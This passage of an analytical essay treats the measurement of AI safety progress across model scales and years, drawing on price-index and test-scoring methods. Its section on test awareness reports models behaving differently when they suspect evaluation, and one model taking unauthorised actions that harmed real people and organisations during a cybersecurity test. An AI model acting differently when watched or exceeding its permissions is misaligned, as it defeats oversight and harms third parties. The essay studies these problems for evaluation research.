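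The counterpart for a safety technique is the reservation rate, the failure rate at which a developer would be indifferent between using the technique and doing without it. If developers care only about failures, this is the failure rate of the best technique they already have, which they can measure. In the running example the reservation rate is 20% at both scales, so developers would adopt the new technique only on small models. The result is the best-available curve described earlier. If the new technique also made the model less useful, developers would want fewer failures in return, so the reservation rate would be lower than 20%.

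Suppose instead that a new technique cuts the failure rate from 20% to 5% on frontier models but needs abilities that small models lack, so their failure rate stays at 20%. The small models should count as showing no progress, not as missing data. With equal weights, the index is then (20 + 5)/40 = 0.63. Leaving out the small models would give 0.25.

A new scale raises the opposite problem, because the old technique has no result at that scale. The base-weighted index can ignore the new scale, because no models of that size were in use in the earlier year. The current-weighted index needs the failure rate that the old technique would have left at the new scale, which developers can measure afterwards.

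If the old technique no longer works, perhaps because it relied on part of the architecture that has since changed, researchers need a substitute to compare the new technique against. If an untreated model fails 40% of the time, the best old technique that still runs reduces that to 20%, and the new one reduces it to 10%, then progress is twofold against the surviving technique but fourfold against no treatment. The surviving technique is the better substitute, because developers could have used it instead of the new one.

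### Running old and new together

The most direct way to link two years is to run old techniques on new models and new techniques on old models. Suppose last year's technique left a failure rate of 20% on last year's model, and this year's leaves 12% on this year's model. If the old technique leaves 30% on the new model, the new technique cuts failures on that model by 60%. If the old technique leaves 10%, the new one is worse on that model, and the whole improvement came from the model.

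Testing the new technique on the old model as well gives a second ratio. As with the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, a large gap between the two ratios suggests that the gain depends on the model.

Linking only neighbouring years over a five-year period takes 13 combinations of technique and model at each scale. Testing every year's technique on every year's model takes 25 combinations, or 75 training runs with three seeds per combination, and a sixth year adds 11 more combinations. The full set is worth the extra compute where researchers have it. On any single model, the ratios between techniques satisfy the circularity test exactly, so the first and last techniques can be compared directly, without a chain. The full set would also have exposed the false 80% improvement, since the first and last techniques in that example are the same.

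### Who can still run last year's models

Much of this is impossible for outside researchers, because companies retire their models quickly. Anthropic retired a version of Claude Opus 4.1 dated August 5, 2025 exactly a year later, according to its *Model deprecations*. In June 2026 it retired Claude Sonnet 4, on which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had tried one of their agents' ideas, two months after they published their results. By late January 2027, Haiku 4.5 will be the only Claude model from 2025 that may still be available on Anthropic's standard service. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

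Model retirement already has a large effect on published research. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Of those that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% used at least one version that its provider had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% used at least one that no longer ran. In 1,348 papers, none of the closed models used still ran. Only 14% of mentions of these models gave the exact version, so even someone with access to the old models often couldn't tell which one to run.

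*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found that 42% of the model uses it traced involved a model that was retired, or due to be, within two years of publication. Models can disappear much sooner: *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) checked eight model variants a month after testing them and found that the provider had withdrawn four. The paper recommends keeping every raw output and dating every measurement. Saved outputs let other researchers score the old answers again, but don't let them test a new technique on the old model.

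Many techniques also need more access than a company's online service provides. Outsiders can add a written instruction or a filter to a model offered this way, but steering requires access to the model's internal signals, and most alignment techniques require further training. OpenAI has offered customers some further training, but it will stop accepting new training jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027.

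Old training methods can be as hard to recover as old models. Dong and colleagues note that even developers who publish a model's weights (the values of its parameters) often keep the training data, code and other important details private. Outsiders can then apply a new technique to the published model, but can't repeat what the developer did to make it safe. Techniques that change the pretraining data are the hardest to compare, because testing one on an old model means retraining that model from scratch.

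Some developers have taken steps that would help. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It says it retires old models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number. So far it has made one exception. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use Opus 3 after its retirement in January 2026, and researchers can request access through the API. Anthropic has not promised this for other models. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

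Preserved weights would let a developer's own staff test new techniques on old models. But a released model has already had safety training, so the test would show what a new technique adds to the old one, not how well it works in place of the old one. Comparing the two requires the base model from before safety training and the old training procedure, and Anthropic's commitment doesn't mention either.

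Researchers could link one year's results to the next more cheaply by using the notice period before a model is retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for public models, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models. In that time, researchers could run the newest instructions and filters on the outgoing model, and the older ones on its replacement. Outsiders cannot make this link after the model is shut down.

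Models with published weights avoid the problem of retirement, and Wolfrath and colleagues recommend storing a copy with the paper. A fixed set of such models, with several sizes and their base versions, would let researchers compare any two years' techniques directly, as long as the techniques still ran. But the open models that researchers use are mostly small, with a median size of 8 billion parameters in the papers that Dong and colleagues examined. The links between years are therefore weakest at frontier scale, where a ranking reversal would matter most and outsiders would be least able to detect it.

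## Adjusting for tests and attacks that change

Keeping old models available solves only part of the problem, because safety tests change too. Researchers replace a test when models stop failing it, or when attackers find methods it doesn't cover. Price statisticians face a similar problem with computers. If this year's laptop costs more than last year's but also has more memory, part of the price increase reflects the extra memory and the rest is inflation. Separating the two is called quality adjustment.

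### Three ways to compare unlike computers

The simplest method, matched models, avoids the problem. The statistician records a laptop's exact specification and checks the price of that same laptop each month. Statistics Canada mostly works this way, tracking unchanging products in the same shops. But as shops stop selling some of the laptops, the sample shrinks and the remaining models get older, and shops may be selling those off cheaply.

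Overlap pricing links an old model to its replacement through a month when both were on sale. The IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a draft chapter of a manual for statistical offices, gives this example:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25 | 28 | – |
| New model | – | 30 | 35 |

1. From January to February, the old model's price rises by a factor of 28/25 = 1.12.
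2. From February to March, the new model's price rises by a factor of 35/30 = 1.167.
3. Multiplying the two gives 1.307, a rise of 31%.

Comparing 35 directly with 25 would give a rise of 40%. The overlap method gives a smaller rise because it treats the gap between 28 and 30 in February as the value of the new model's better quality. This is correct only if the gap reflected quality alone, so the choice of month matters. The IMF chapter warns that price collectors tend to keep pricing an old item until it disappears, when its price may be unusual.

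Hedonic regression estimates the value of each feature from the prices of many products. In its simplest form, it fits the equation

ln(price) = a + b × (features) + d × (date)

where the date is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient b measures the value of the features, and d measures the price change that remains after allowing for them. Suppose that shops sell two laptops each year, and that they differ only in memory:

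| | Memory | Price |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 8 GB | $800 |
| First year | 32 GB | $1,250 |
| Second year | 16 GB | $900 |
| Second year | 64 GB | $1,406 |

The average price rises by 12.5%. In the regression, each doubling of memory multiplies the price by 1.25, and the second year multiplies it by 0.9. For the same amount of memory, prices therefore fall by 10%, even though no laptop is on sale in both years. According to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *Quality adjustment during calculation of the prices in the comparison period*, Japan uses hedonic methods every month for televisions, cameras, and desktop and notebook computers.

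Real products differ in many ways, and leaving a feature out of the regression distorts the estimated values of the others. The IMF chapter uses data on washing machines sold in Britain. When capacity was the only feature in the regression, an extra kilogram appeared to raise the price by about 19%. After adding other features, such as brand, warranty and energy cost, the figure was about 11%. Larger machines tend to be better in other ways too, and the first estimate included the effect of those differences on price.

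### Replacing a safety test

Applying these methods to safety tests is again an extrapolation. Researchers run both years' techniques on an unchanged test, which is the equivalent of a matched model. This works until the test saturates and models hardly ever fail it. If last year's technique fails 10 of 1,000 cases and this year's fails 5, failures have halved, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

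An unchanged test also contains only old attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has tracked their hacking abilities since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the institute has built progressively harder evaluations to keep pace. Those evaluations measure capability rather than safety, but safety tests become outdated in the same way.

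The overlap method runs the old and new tests on the same models and uses the ratio of the two failure rates as a link factor. In this invented example, everyone uses last year's technique:

| | Small models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, old test | 10% | 10% |
| Failure rate, new test | 30% | 12% |
| Link factor | 3 | 1.2 |

Suppose this year's technique halves failures at both scales but is measured only on the new test, where it fails 15% of the time on small models and 6% on frontier models. Dividing each rate by the link factor for its scale gives a rate equivalent to 5% on the old test at both scales, which is half the old rate.

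But if researchers measure the link only on small models, which take less compute to test, and apply it to frontier models, they get 6/3 = 2%, and failures appear to have fallen by 80%. Applying the frontier factor to small models gives 15/1.2 = 12.5%, so a technique that halved failures appears to have increased them. Averaging the two factors gives the wrong answer at both scales.

A single link factor works for every scale only if switching to the new test multiplies failure rates by the same amount at every scale, which is the factoring condition applied to tests instead of techniques. Using a separate factor for each scale removes that requirement, but the factor can still depend on the technique. Suppose researchers developed this year's technique using the old test. On frontier models, it fails 4% of the time on the old test and 12% on the new one, while last year's technique fails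 10% of the time on the old test and 12% on the new one. This year's technique therefore reduces failures by 60% on the old test and not at all on the new one. No link factor can reconcile these results, because this year's technique protects against the old attacks but not the new ones.

The best solution, where possible, is to run last year's technique on the new test too, which allows a direct comparison between the two techniques without a link factor. Running both techniques on both tests also shows whether progress depends on the attack. Overlap pricing is more useful when the old technique no longer runs, or when its model has been retired and only its scores remain.

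Researchers who need a link between the old test and the new one should measure it before the old test saturates. If models fail 100 of 1,000 cases on the old test and 400 of 1,000 on the new one, the link is a factor of 4, with a 95% range of about 3.3 to 4.9. If researchers wait until models fail only 5 cases on the old test and 200 on the new one, the factor is 40, but the range is about 17 to 97.

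A worse mistake is to skip the overlap and assume that the new test's first result equals the old test's last one. In the IMF's example, this means assuming that the new model already cost 35 in February. The whole jump from 28 to 35 then counts as better quality, and the measured price rise is 12% instead of 31%. The IMF chapter says statisticians should never do this. For safety tests, this method would never show progress in a year when the test changed.

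Whether to adjust for stronger attacks depends on what the measure is for. Suppose a new technique halves the failures from every attack, while attackers find methods that double the failures. The new technique is twice as good as the old one, but users are no safer. A measure of techniques should hold the attacks fixed, whereas a measure of users' safety should use the attacks they face each year.

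### A regression for failure rates

A hedonic regression could use results from many studies, even if no study ran every technique on every test. One version would be

ln(failure rate) = a + b × ln(attack effort) + c × (test type) + e × ln(scale) + d × (year)

Attack effort could be the number of attempts per case or the compute the attacker uses. If d is −0.69, failures have halved after allowing for everything else in the equation, since exp(−0.69) is about 0.5.

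This equation assumes the same yearly progress at every scale, so it can't represent a ranking reversal. In the running example, with equal numbers of results at the two scales, the regression gives the geometric mean of the two ratios, √(0.25 × 1.25) = 0.56. That is a 44% fall in failures, which is wrong at both scales. Adding a term for year multiplied by scale fixes this by giving a separate figure for each scale.

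The equation also assumes that extra attack effort raises failures by the same factor at every scale. Howe and colleagues found that attackers gained less from extra compute against larger models, so the equation needs a term for the interaction between effort and scale. Estimating each extra term requires more data, but most safety studies cover only a few model sizes.

The hardest problem is that new techniques, stronger attacks and larger models tend to arrive together. Suppose the failure rate is 20% in both years, but every test in the second year used ten times the attack effort. The extra effort may have made no difference and the techniques may not have improved, or the extra effort may have doubled the failure rate while better techniques halved it. Both explanations fit the data, and more results of the same kind won't distinguish them. Only testing old techniques against new attacks,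 or new techniques against old attacks, can do that.

The equation also can't use a failure rate of zero, because zero has no logarithm. Leaving out such results would discard the best techniques and understate progress. A logistic regression, which models the chance of failure in each test case, avoids this problem but not the others.

### Item response theory

Exam boards also have to compare people who took different tests. Item response theory does this by estimating the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

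probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%. We can still compare two people who have no questions in common, as long as others have answered questions from both tests. For AI safety, "ability" would be a model's resistance to misbehaviour, and the questions would be test cases.

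The probability of success rises with ability on every question, so a candidate who is more likely than another to succeed on one question is more likely to succeed on all of them. A common extension gives each question a slope, which sets how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates. Candidates keep the same order on every question as long as the slopes are positive.

This assumption conflicts with the overlap example. Small and frontier models both fail the old test 10% of the time, so if the test's questions are equally difficult, the theory assigns them equal ability. It then predicts that they will fail the new test equally often, but small models fail it 30% of the time and frontier models 12%. Exam researchers call such a difference between equally able groups differential item functioning, and they check for it because it may mean that a question is unfair to one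 group.

The theory allows the ranking of techniques to change with scale if every combination of technique and scale has its own ability. It rules this out only if researchers also assume that each technique adds the same amount of ability at every scale. It never allows one technique to be better than another against some attacks and worse against others.

The best-known use of this approach in AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

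score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

The paper estimated these values from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula depends only on differences in capability, so the scale needs a fixed starting point. The paper sets one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the published index instead fixes the scale with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

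For example, the paper estimates the capability of the original GPT-4 at 1.60 and that of GPT-5 at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 17% and 93%. A much easier benchmark would give both models nearly 100%, and a much harder one would give both nearly 0%. The index can therefore track progress for longer than any single benchmark can.

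Unlike standard item response theory, the method uses each benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions. Splitting one benchmark into two would therefore roughly double its influence. A safety index built this way could give too much weight to whichever kind of attack had the most published tests. According to the paper, the method probably also overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models score well on them yet. A safety test that hardly any model fails would cause the opposite problem, because its scores would give little information about how easy it is.

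According to the paper, no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities, and which of two models ranks higher can depend on the subject. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. Overall, though, the predictions were good. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the method explained 71% of the variation on average.

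The index also agrees closely with a capability measure built from other benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports a rank correlation of 0.97 between the two across 118 model versions. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the two measures still put about 7% of model pairs in opposite orders, mostly pairs with similar ability. These disagreements matter little for a chart that runs from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but they matter more for comparing two leading safety techniques, which usually perform similarly.

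It is also less clear that safety has one main dimension. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of adversarial training depended on which attack the test used. Researchers could fit a version with several abilities, such as resistance to different attacks. This would allow rankings to reverse between tests, but a single progress figure would need a weight for each ability. A simpler check is to fit the one-dimensional version and see whether its errors differ between small and frontier models.

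### Safety scores that follow general ability

So far the test itself has changed. But an unchanged test can also start to measure something different because the models taking it have changed. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far scores on safety tests simply reflect general ability. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense.
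2. They combined the scores into one number per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most between models. This captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They calculated the Spearman rank correlation between this number and each model's score on a safety test, arranged so that higher scores were safer.

| Test | What it covers | Correlation with ability |
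|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, a combined score that captures 71% of the variation in the ability tests has a correlation of roughly √0.71, or 84%, with a typical ability test. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore followed general ability almost as closely as a typical ability test did. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. They recommend reporting the correlation with ability for every new safety test.

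A negative correlation between capability and a safety score can hide progress, just as a positive one can exaggerate it. More capable models were more sycophantic, so a technique that reduced sycophancy could appear useless if researchers compared this year's model with last year's.

These results describe models from 2024 or earlier, and a sample of 26 is small. Sampling error alone gives the ETHICS correlation a 95% range of roughly 63% to 92%, and models from the same family aren't independent. Ability is only part of the explanation, since post-training mattered more than size in *aiXamine*. A safety gain can be real even when the correlation is high. If a model repeats fewer falsehoods because it has learned more facts, its users still benefit, but the improvement didn't come from a safety technique.

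Comparing both techniques on the same model removes most of this problem. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. The score therefore mostly reflected how much each model knew, but they accept that it may still isolate calibration when researchers use it to compare methods on a single model.

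Even this comparison can mislead if a technique changes the model's ability. RLHF, for example, raised the accuracy of Bai and colleagues' larger models. Since TruthfulQA scores follow ability so closely, part of RLHF's growing benefit on that test may have come from a gain in ability. Testing both techniques for ability as well as safety would help show how large that part was.

### Models that suspect a test

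A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on pre-release tests of models. In 96% of episodes in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. Tools read the model's internal signals, and a judge then scores whether awareness of the test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema argues that Anthropic has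 said little about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

In a test, a model might behave better because it thinks someone is checking, or worse because it thinks nobody can be hurt. During a cybersecurity test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

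A simple formula shows what this does to comparisons between years. Let w be the share of test cases in which the model believes it is being tested. Then

measured failure rate = w × (failure rate when it believes this) + (1 − w) × (failure rate otherwise)

Suppose that in both years a model fails 5% of the time when it believes it is being tested and 20% of the time otherwise. If w, the share of test cases in which the model believes it is being tested, rises from 30% to 90%, the measured failure rate falls from 15.5% to 6.5%. This is a 58% drop, although the model would behave no better in ordinary use. If the model instead fails 30% of the time when it believes it is being tested, the same change in w raises the measured rate from 23% to 29%.

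Once models have learned to recognise a test, the test has changed, even if every question is identical. An IMF manual allows direct price comparisons only between items that are "essentially the same", and the test no longer meets that condition.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested.

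Researchers could try to adjust by counting only the episodes in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested. If it showed suspicion in 96% of 1,000 episodes, only 40 would remain. If the model failed in 4 of those, its failure rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The remaining episodes may also be unusual, since something about them kept the model from suspecting a test. It would be better to run the same cases with and without the clues that reveal a test, although a capable model may notice clues that researchers miss.

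Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is much weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

Test awareness could make two techniques appear to swap rank as models get larger when they don't. Suppose technique A leaves a failure rate of 2% when a model believes it is being tested and 30% when it doesn't, while technique B leaves 10% either way. Suppose also that small models believe they are being tested in 10% of test cases and frontier models in 96%, but that both believe it only 10% of the time in ordinary use.

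| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, in tests | 27% | 10% |
| Frontier models, in tests | 3% | 10% |
| Both scales, in ordinary use | 27% | 10% |

In tests, technique B does better on small models and technique A does better on frontier models. In ordinary use, B is better at both scales. More test cases and training runs would only make the false reversal look more convincing, and running both techniques on the same frontier model would still favour A. To detect the error, researchers would have to measure how each technique's failure rate changes when the model believes it is being tested.

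## Seven candidate measures compared on one example

Suppose researchers have dealt with noise, missing models and changing tests, and trust every number in the running example. The old technique leaves a failure rate of 20% on both small and frontier models, while the new one leaves 5% on small models and 25% on frontier models. Frontier models account for 10% of use in the first year and 80% in the second. The researchers still have to choose what to report, and seven reasonable measures each give a different answer.

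| Measure | Change in failures | Data needed | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed small scale | Down 75% | Both techniques on small models | 6 small |
| Current frontier scale | Up 25% | Both techniques on frontier models | 6 frontier |
| Base-weighted index | Down 65% | Both techniques at both scales, first year's use | 6 small, 6 frontier |
| Current-weighted index | Up 5% | Both techniques at both scales, second year's use | 6 small, 6 frontier |
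| Fisher index | Down 39% | Both techniques at both scales, both years' use | 6 small, 6 frontier |
| Best-available curve | Down 75% on small models, unchanged on frontier models | Every technique that might be best, at both scales | 3 small and 3 frontier per technique |
| Dominance rule | No verdict | Both techniques at every scale | 6 per scale |

Under the dominance rule, a new technique counts as progress only if it is better at one or more scales and worse at none. The last column assumes three training runs for each combination and excludes tuning.

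Frontier runs account for nearly all the cost. If a frontier model has 100 times as many parameters as a small one, six small runs add only about 1% to the cost of six frontier runs. Progress at a fixed small scale is therefore the only cheap measure. Anyone who has paid for the frontier runs can calculate most of the other measures for little more than the cost of collecting usage data.

### Whose decision each measure serves

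A company that runs a small model on phones needs only the first measure. The new technique would cut its failures by three quarters, whatever happens on frontier models. But this measure is also the easiest to game, because runs take so little compute that a researcher can try hundreds of variants and publish the luckiest without retesting it. Gains on the fixed model also stop being useful once people no longer use that model.

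A frontier developer deciding whether to switch techniques needs the second measure. By that measure, it should keep the old technique. Outsiders can rarely check such a figure. Because the developer chooses what to compare, it could truthfully report a large improvement by comparing the new technique only with an untreated model.

A regulator might consider requiring everyone to use the new technique. The current-weighted index estimates that this rule would cause 5% more failures with today's mix of use. The base-weighted index gives the effect on last year's mix, so it is more useful for judging whether an earlier decision was sensible at the time. Both depend on whether the regulator counts users or actions, so companies would have reason to argue for the count that suited them. Setting the method before the results arrive would make it harder for them to do so.

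Probably no decision should depend on the Fisher index, though it might suit a long published series in which neither the first year nor the last deserves priority. If it were published alone, readers would see a 39% improvement but not the rise in failures on frontier models.

### What the best-available curve assumes

A research funder wants to know what a year's research has added to the techniques already available. The best-available curve shows this directly, because it falls only at scales where a new technique beats every earlier one. Since developers can keep using old techniques, the curve can rise on an unchanged model and test only if a technique is lost. A technique could be lost if a company closes without publishing it, or if it depends on a part of the model that newer architectures lack. If the old technique stopped working on frontier models, the curve there would rise from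 20% to 25%.

The curve also assumes that people know which technique is best at each scale. A frontier developer who relied on small-model results would choose the new technique and end up 5 points above the curve. Closing this gap takes a frontier test of two existing techniques, so a funder may sometimes reduce failures more cheaply by paying for tests than by paying for new methods.

Noise makes the measured curve fall even without progress, so a field could improve its score just by publishing more techniques. Suppose researchers publish ten new techniques every year, each with a true failure rate of 20% and each tested on its own set of 200 questions. The lowest measured rate averages about 15.7% after one year and 13.6% after five, an apparent improvement of 13%. A lucky result stays on the curve until somebody repeats the test.

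The curve also needs a limit on side effects, because a technique that makes a model refuse every request would permanently reduce it to zero. Even with that limit, the curve has a separate value for each scale, and combining these values into one number again requires deciding how to weight them.

### When the dominance rule gives no verdict

The dominance rule is the only one of the seven measures that uses no weights. If the new technique has a lower failure rate at every scale, every weighted average of the ratios is below 1, so people who disagree about the weights would still agree on the direction of change. The rule also distinguishes a reversal from the other three ways a gain can depend on scale. It counts equal, shrinking and growing gains as progress but gives no result for a reversal, whereas the Fisher index shows a fall in failures in all four cases.

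This makes the rule suitable for a regulator who would require one technique for all model sizes. When the rule yields no verdict, the regulator has reason to look at each scale separately. In this example, the regulator could require the new technique only for small models.

The verdict also depends on whether the new technique replaces the old one. If developers can use either, the relevant comparison is between last year's best-available curve and this year's. This year's curve passes the dominance rule because small models fail less often and frontier models fail as often as before.

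The rule does not account for the size of a gain. A technique passes if it cuts failures by 1% at every scale, but not if it cuts them by 90% at four scales and raises them slightly at another.

This measure is also sensitive to noise. Suppose a new technique is truly better at five scales, each time by one standard error of the comparison. The chance that it measures better at all five is only 0.84^5, or 42%. A more lenient version would withhold the verdict only if the new technique is significantly worse at some scale. But using fewer test cases would then make it easier for a worse technique to pass. With 100 test cases per technique, about 87% of studies would miss the rise from 20% to 25% on frontier models.

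Drug trials deal with this by reversing the burden of proof. In a non-inferiority trial, a company must show that its drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a stated margin. Doing the same for safety techniques would take many test cases. If two techniques both leave a failure rate of 20% and the margin is 2 percentage points, each must be tested on about 3,100 cases at each scale for the new one to have a 50% chance of passing.

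### Splitting a change between technique and scale

Developers usually change techniques and scale together, so people want to know how much each contributed. Suppose a user moves from a small model with the old technique to a frontier model with the new one, and the failure rate rises 5 points, from 20% to 25%.

If the technique changes first, the failure rate falls to 5%, and moving to the frontier model then raises it to 25%. If the scale changes first, the failure rate stays at 20%, and the new technique then raises it to 25%.

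| Order of the steps | Technique's share | Scale's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique first | −15 points | +20 points | +5 points |
| Scale first | +5 points | 0 points | +5 points |
| Shapley average | −5 points | +10 points | +5 points |

The last row uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint payoff fairly among partners. It averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. The shares always add up to the total, and nobody has to justify putting one factor first.

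But the technique lowers failures by 15 points on small models and raises them by 5 on frontier models. Its Shapley value of −5 points is the equally weighted average of these two effects, so it greatly understates the benefit on small models and wrongly implies that the technique reduces failures on frontier models.

The split requires measuring all four combinations of technique and scale, and researchers in other parts of computer science have sometimes tested the two that did not occur historically. In 2020, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested them for SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, which suggests that software and hardware had contributed about equally.

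Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who describe that experiment, applied the Shapley value to language models. They couldn't retrain the models in every combination, so they fitted a formula to published results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and used it to predict the missing ones. In simplified form, the formula was

loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−a·Y) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b·Y)

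N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and Y is the number of years since a starting date. The constants a and b set the speed of algorithmic progress. Using this equation, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of about 5 to 14 months.

Ho and colleagues used a Shapley analysis to attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 5 to 40% to better algorithms. The split depended on which models they compared. Algorithms contributed about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM, but only about 7% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. The researchers think the share from algorithms fell mainly because spending on compute grew faster than algorithms improved.

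Another calculation in the same paper attributes a larger share of progress to algorithms. Between 2014 and 2023, the estimated gain from algorithms was a factor of 22,000, while the compute used in training grew about a millionfold. The product of these two factors is called "effective compute", and on a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42% of its growth. The Shapley analysis divides the improvement in prediction instead, so the two methods measure different things.

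Both calculations assume that progress doesn't depend on scale. In the formula, a year of progress shrinks each term by a factor that is the same for every model size, so it can't produce a reversal. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time. These predicted new results almost as well, so the data weren't enough to tell whether progress depended on scale. They also warned that some innovations might stop helping as models grew, and that others might do little for small models.

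In later experiments on small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even after adding rough estimates for better data and tokenization. They also cite Whitfill's argument that the link between compute and measured efficiency in the historical data may have inflated estimates of the gain about tenfold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose algorithms and compute both improve tenfold and capability rises a hundredfold. Better algorithms alone would not have raised capability, and extra compute alone would have raised it tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed nothing if they are counted before compute and half of the rise if they are counted after it. The Shapley value is the average of the two, a quarter.

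Some forecasters use a single figure for algorithmic progress. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that effective compute ignores any dependence on scale but uses it as a helpful simplification. This simplification is easier to defend for capabilities, where most measured gains at least have the same sign at every scale. When the better of two safety techniques changes with scale, a single figure can have the wrong sign.

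### AILuminate's moving reference

Published safety scores mostly rate whole models instead of comparing techniques across scales. For example, *AILuminate* (2025) introduced the first full version of the AILuminate benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark sends a chat system prompts from 12 categories of hazard, and a group of AI evaluators judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's safety rules. MLCommons publishes 12,000 prompts for practice and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test, so a developer can't raise its grade by training on the official test questions.

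| Grade | Rule-breaking answers |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many as the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many as the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many as the reference |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference |
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of answers |

The reference combines the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons describes a "Good" grade as competitive with the current state of the art. All the grades except "Excellent" are therefore relative, and AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) lists this among the benchmark's limitations.

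A model's relative grade can change when only the reference changes. In the running example, a frontier model and a small reference model both fail 20% of the time with the old technique, so the frontier model's grade is Good. If MLCommons then adopted a new reference that used the new technique and failed 5% of the time, the frontier model would fail four times as often as the reference. Its grade would drop to Poor, even though no known technique could have made it safer.

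If every system halved its failures, though, no relative grade would change. A fixed reference would solve both problems, but "Good" would gradually stop meaning "competitive with the state of the art."

The grades are also too coarse to measure most yearly gains. If a model's failures fell from 1.4 times the reference's to 0.6 times, a 57% drop, its grade would still be Good. To compare techniques, a developer could apply each one to the same model and use the underlying percentages instead of the grades.

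MLCommons has also released a draft jailbreak test that measures how much a system's safety declines under attack. The measure holds the model fixed, but it can favor systems that were less safe before the attack. A system whose failure rate rises from 30% to 35% has a smaller decline than one whose rate rises from 1% to 10%, even though the second fails far less often under attack.

### Comparisons between successive models

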